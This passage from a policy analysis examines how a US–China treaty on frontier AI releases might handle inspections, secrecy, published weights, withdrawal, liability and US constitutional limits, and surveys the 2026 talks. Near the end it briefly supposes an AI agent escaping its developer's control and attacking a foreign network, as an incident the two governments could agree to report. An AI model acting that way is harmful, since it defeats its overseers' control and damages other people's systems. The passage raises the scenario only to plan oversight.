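An AI treaty would also differ politically from the NPT, because it would have to start with inspections of the United States and China. The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include these two, to accept the inspections it imposes on others. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. An AI treaty that relied on the Council would therefore have no penalty for its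 two most important members.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspectors from a rival country could learn how to build a better model. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and they would be reluctant to let Chinese staff read an American laboratory's code. China would have similar worries about American intelligence agencies.

MIRI's draft tries to limit the risk of leaks by keeping the data at the secure training site. Inspectors could review it there in person, under supervision, and the developer would keep a log of what they saw. This prevents bulk copying, but an expert could still remember an important idea.

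The scheme in War on the Rocks would expose less information. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site only if something didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The scheme would still need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services.

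Safety tests are harder to share than records of chip use, because the test tasks can be secret or dangerous. Each country could test its own models and report only the result, but the other country would have to trust the tester. A neutral country might run the tests for both, if it had the experts and both countries trusted its security.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can at least confirm that the published model is the one they tested. They compute a digital fingerprint of the tested files and compare it with the fingerprint of the published ones. Users of a hosted model see only its answers, so the developer could quietly switch to another version.

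### Published weights and countries outside the treaty

Mutual recognition is tolerable for hosted models, because a country that changes its mind can still restrict access. For weights, a treaty could extend the 30-day waiting period suggested earlier for American releases, so that every member received notice and could object on listed grounds. That would move the decision from the top row of the first table towards the bottom row, with the false alarms that come with it.

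China may be unwilling to accept a rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing has been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The rule would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, which mostly sell hosted access. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

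Developers could avoid the treaty by moving to countries that hadn't joined it. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading the chemicals it controlled with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join, and every UN member eventually did. Belfield's chip agreement and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues use the same approach.

Trade limits work less well on software. A member can refuse to sell a non-member chips and cloud services, but once the non-member has a model's weights, it can run them on chips it already owns. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A treaty could therefore delay new frontier models in non-member countries but do little about existing ones.

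### Leaving the treaty, and paying for the damage

A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty with the same notice period would give much less warning, because a country that had bought its chips as a member could finish a frontier training run in about 90 days. The notice period should be longer than a training run, and inspections should continue until the notice period ends. Negotiators could also require a departing country to keep allowing inspections of chips it had received under the treaty, though this would be hard to enforce.

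Scholefield and colleagues' treaty does not provide for compensation between countries. Under general international law, a government is not usually responsible for what a private company does, but it can be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to stop people on its territory from seriously harming another country. If a government cleared a model that later helped attackers wreck foreign factories, the injured country would have to show that the review fell below that vague standard. It would also need a court that could hear the case, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

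Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the country was careful and even if a private company owned the object. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

A similar rule for AI would make the government that cleared a model pay for damage the model caused abroad. This would give officials a strong reason to review carefully, and probably to refuse doubtful models. But responsibility would be harder to assign than it was for the satellite that fell on Canada. An attacker might combine models from three countries, one of them modified by third parties, and a claims commission would have to decide how much each had contributed. Under mutual recognition, countries would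 also dispute whether accepting another's clearance gives up the right to claim. A treaty could avoid much of this by limiting liability to governments that skipped an agreed test or hid its result.

### How would a treaty bind American developers?

The president can sign a treaty, but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there, before the United States can ratify it. Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, which needs only a majority in each house, though most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A president acting alone can make an executive agreement that relies on existing presidential powers. Such an agreement could cover a hotline or an exchange of test results, but it could not create a general duty to get approval before a release.

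Even a ratified treaty might not bind a developer unless Congress also passed a statute. The International Court of Justice once ordered the United States to review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the treaties behind the order were not enforceable in American courts without a statute, and that the president could not make them enforceable by memorandum. An AI treaty would almost certainly need a statute to name the responsible agency, set the penalties and give developers a way to appeal.

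If a treaty's members vote to change a threshold, the new one might not automatically become American law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the ozone case mentioned earlier, the D.C. Circuit held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members was not binding American law. The court said that treating it as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. Congress can reduce this problem by specifying in a statute how an agency must respond to the members' decisions. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out if the protocol's schedule gets faster. A statute on AI could require the Commerce Department to adopt a new threshold within 60 days unless Congress objected.

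A treaty would not remove the First Amendment objections to requiring approval before release, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. Inspectors would also have to respect constitutional limits on searches. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required a warrant for many inspections if the owner objected, and it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other countries could claim the same power to refuse, and almost any inspection of a leading AI laboratory might be considered a threat to national security.

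The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar other federal orders over an imminent catastrophic risk, which could stop officials from enforcing a treaty body's decision to pause a model. If that version became law, the statute implementing the treaty would also have to amend it.

A president can probably withdraw from a treaty without asking the Senate, as Bush did with a missile defence treaty in 2002. But the implementing statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it. American developers could then remain under limits that no longer bound their competitors abroad, and would presumably press Congress to repeal the statute quickly.

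### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they are not negotiating a treaty on model releases. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The first meeting on AI took place in September, alongside trade talks, and Chinese state media called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

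Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. Unlike a press release, a treaty would need one definition of what it covers.

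At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails. The only one Bessent described in detail the next day was that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. This guardrail would not affect a commercial release.

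Xi's support for coordination does not commit China to inspections or to a limit on Chinese models. China also reached AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. Those partnerships could later help spread common rules, or they could lead to two rival sets of rules.

The EU has relied mainly on its own law, which applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The EU has also signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention sets general principles and leaves each country to apply them. It does not set a threshold for frontier models or require approval before release.

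Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China should seek limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. Brookings has the better argument for the near term, since neither government has offered to limit its models and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. But a dialogue without limits would not solve the problem of countries with lenient rules.

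The Asia Society warns that the talks could remain "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Agencies can do this work without a treaty. The two sides could also agree on a short list of incidents that each must report, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks a foreign network. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
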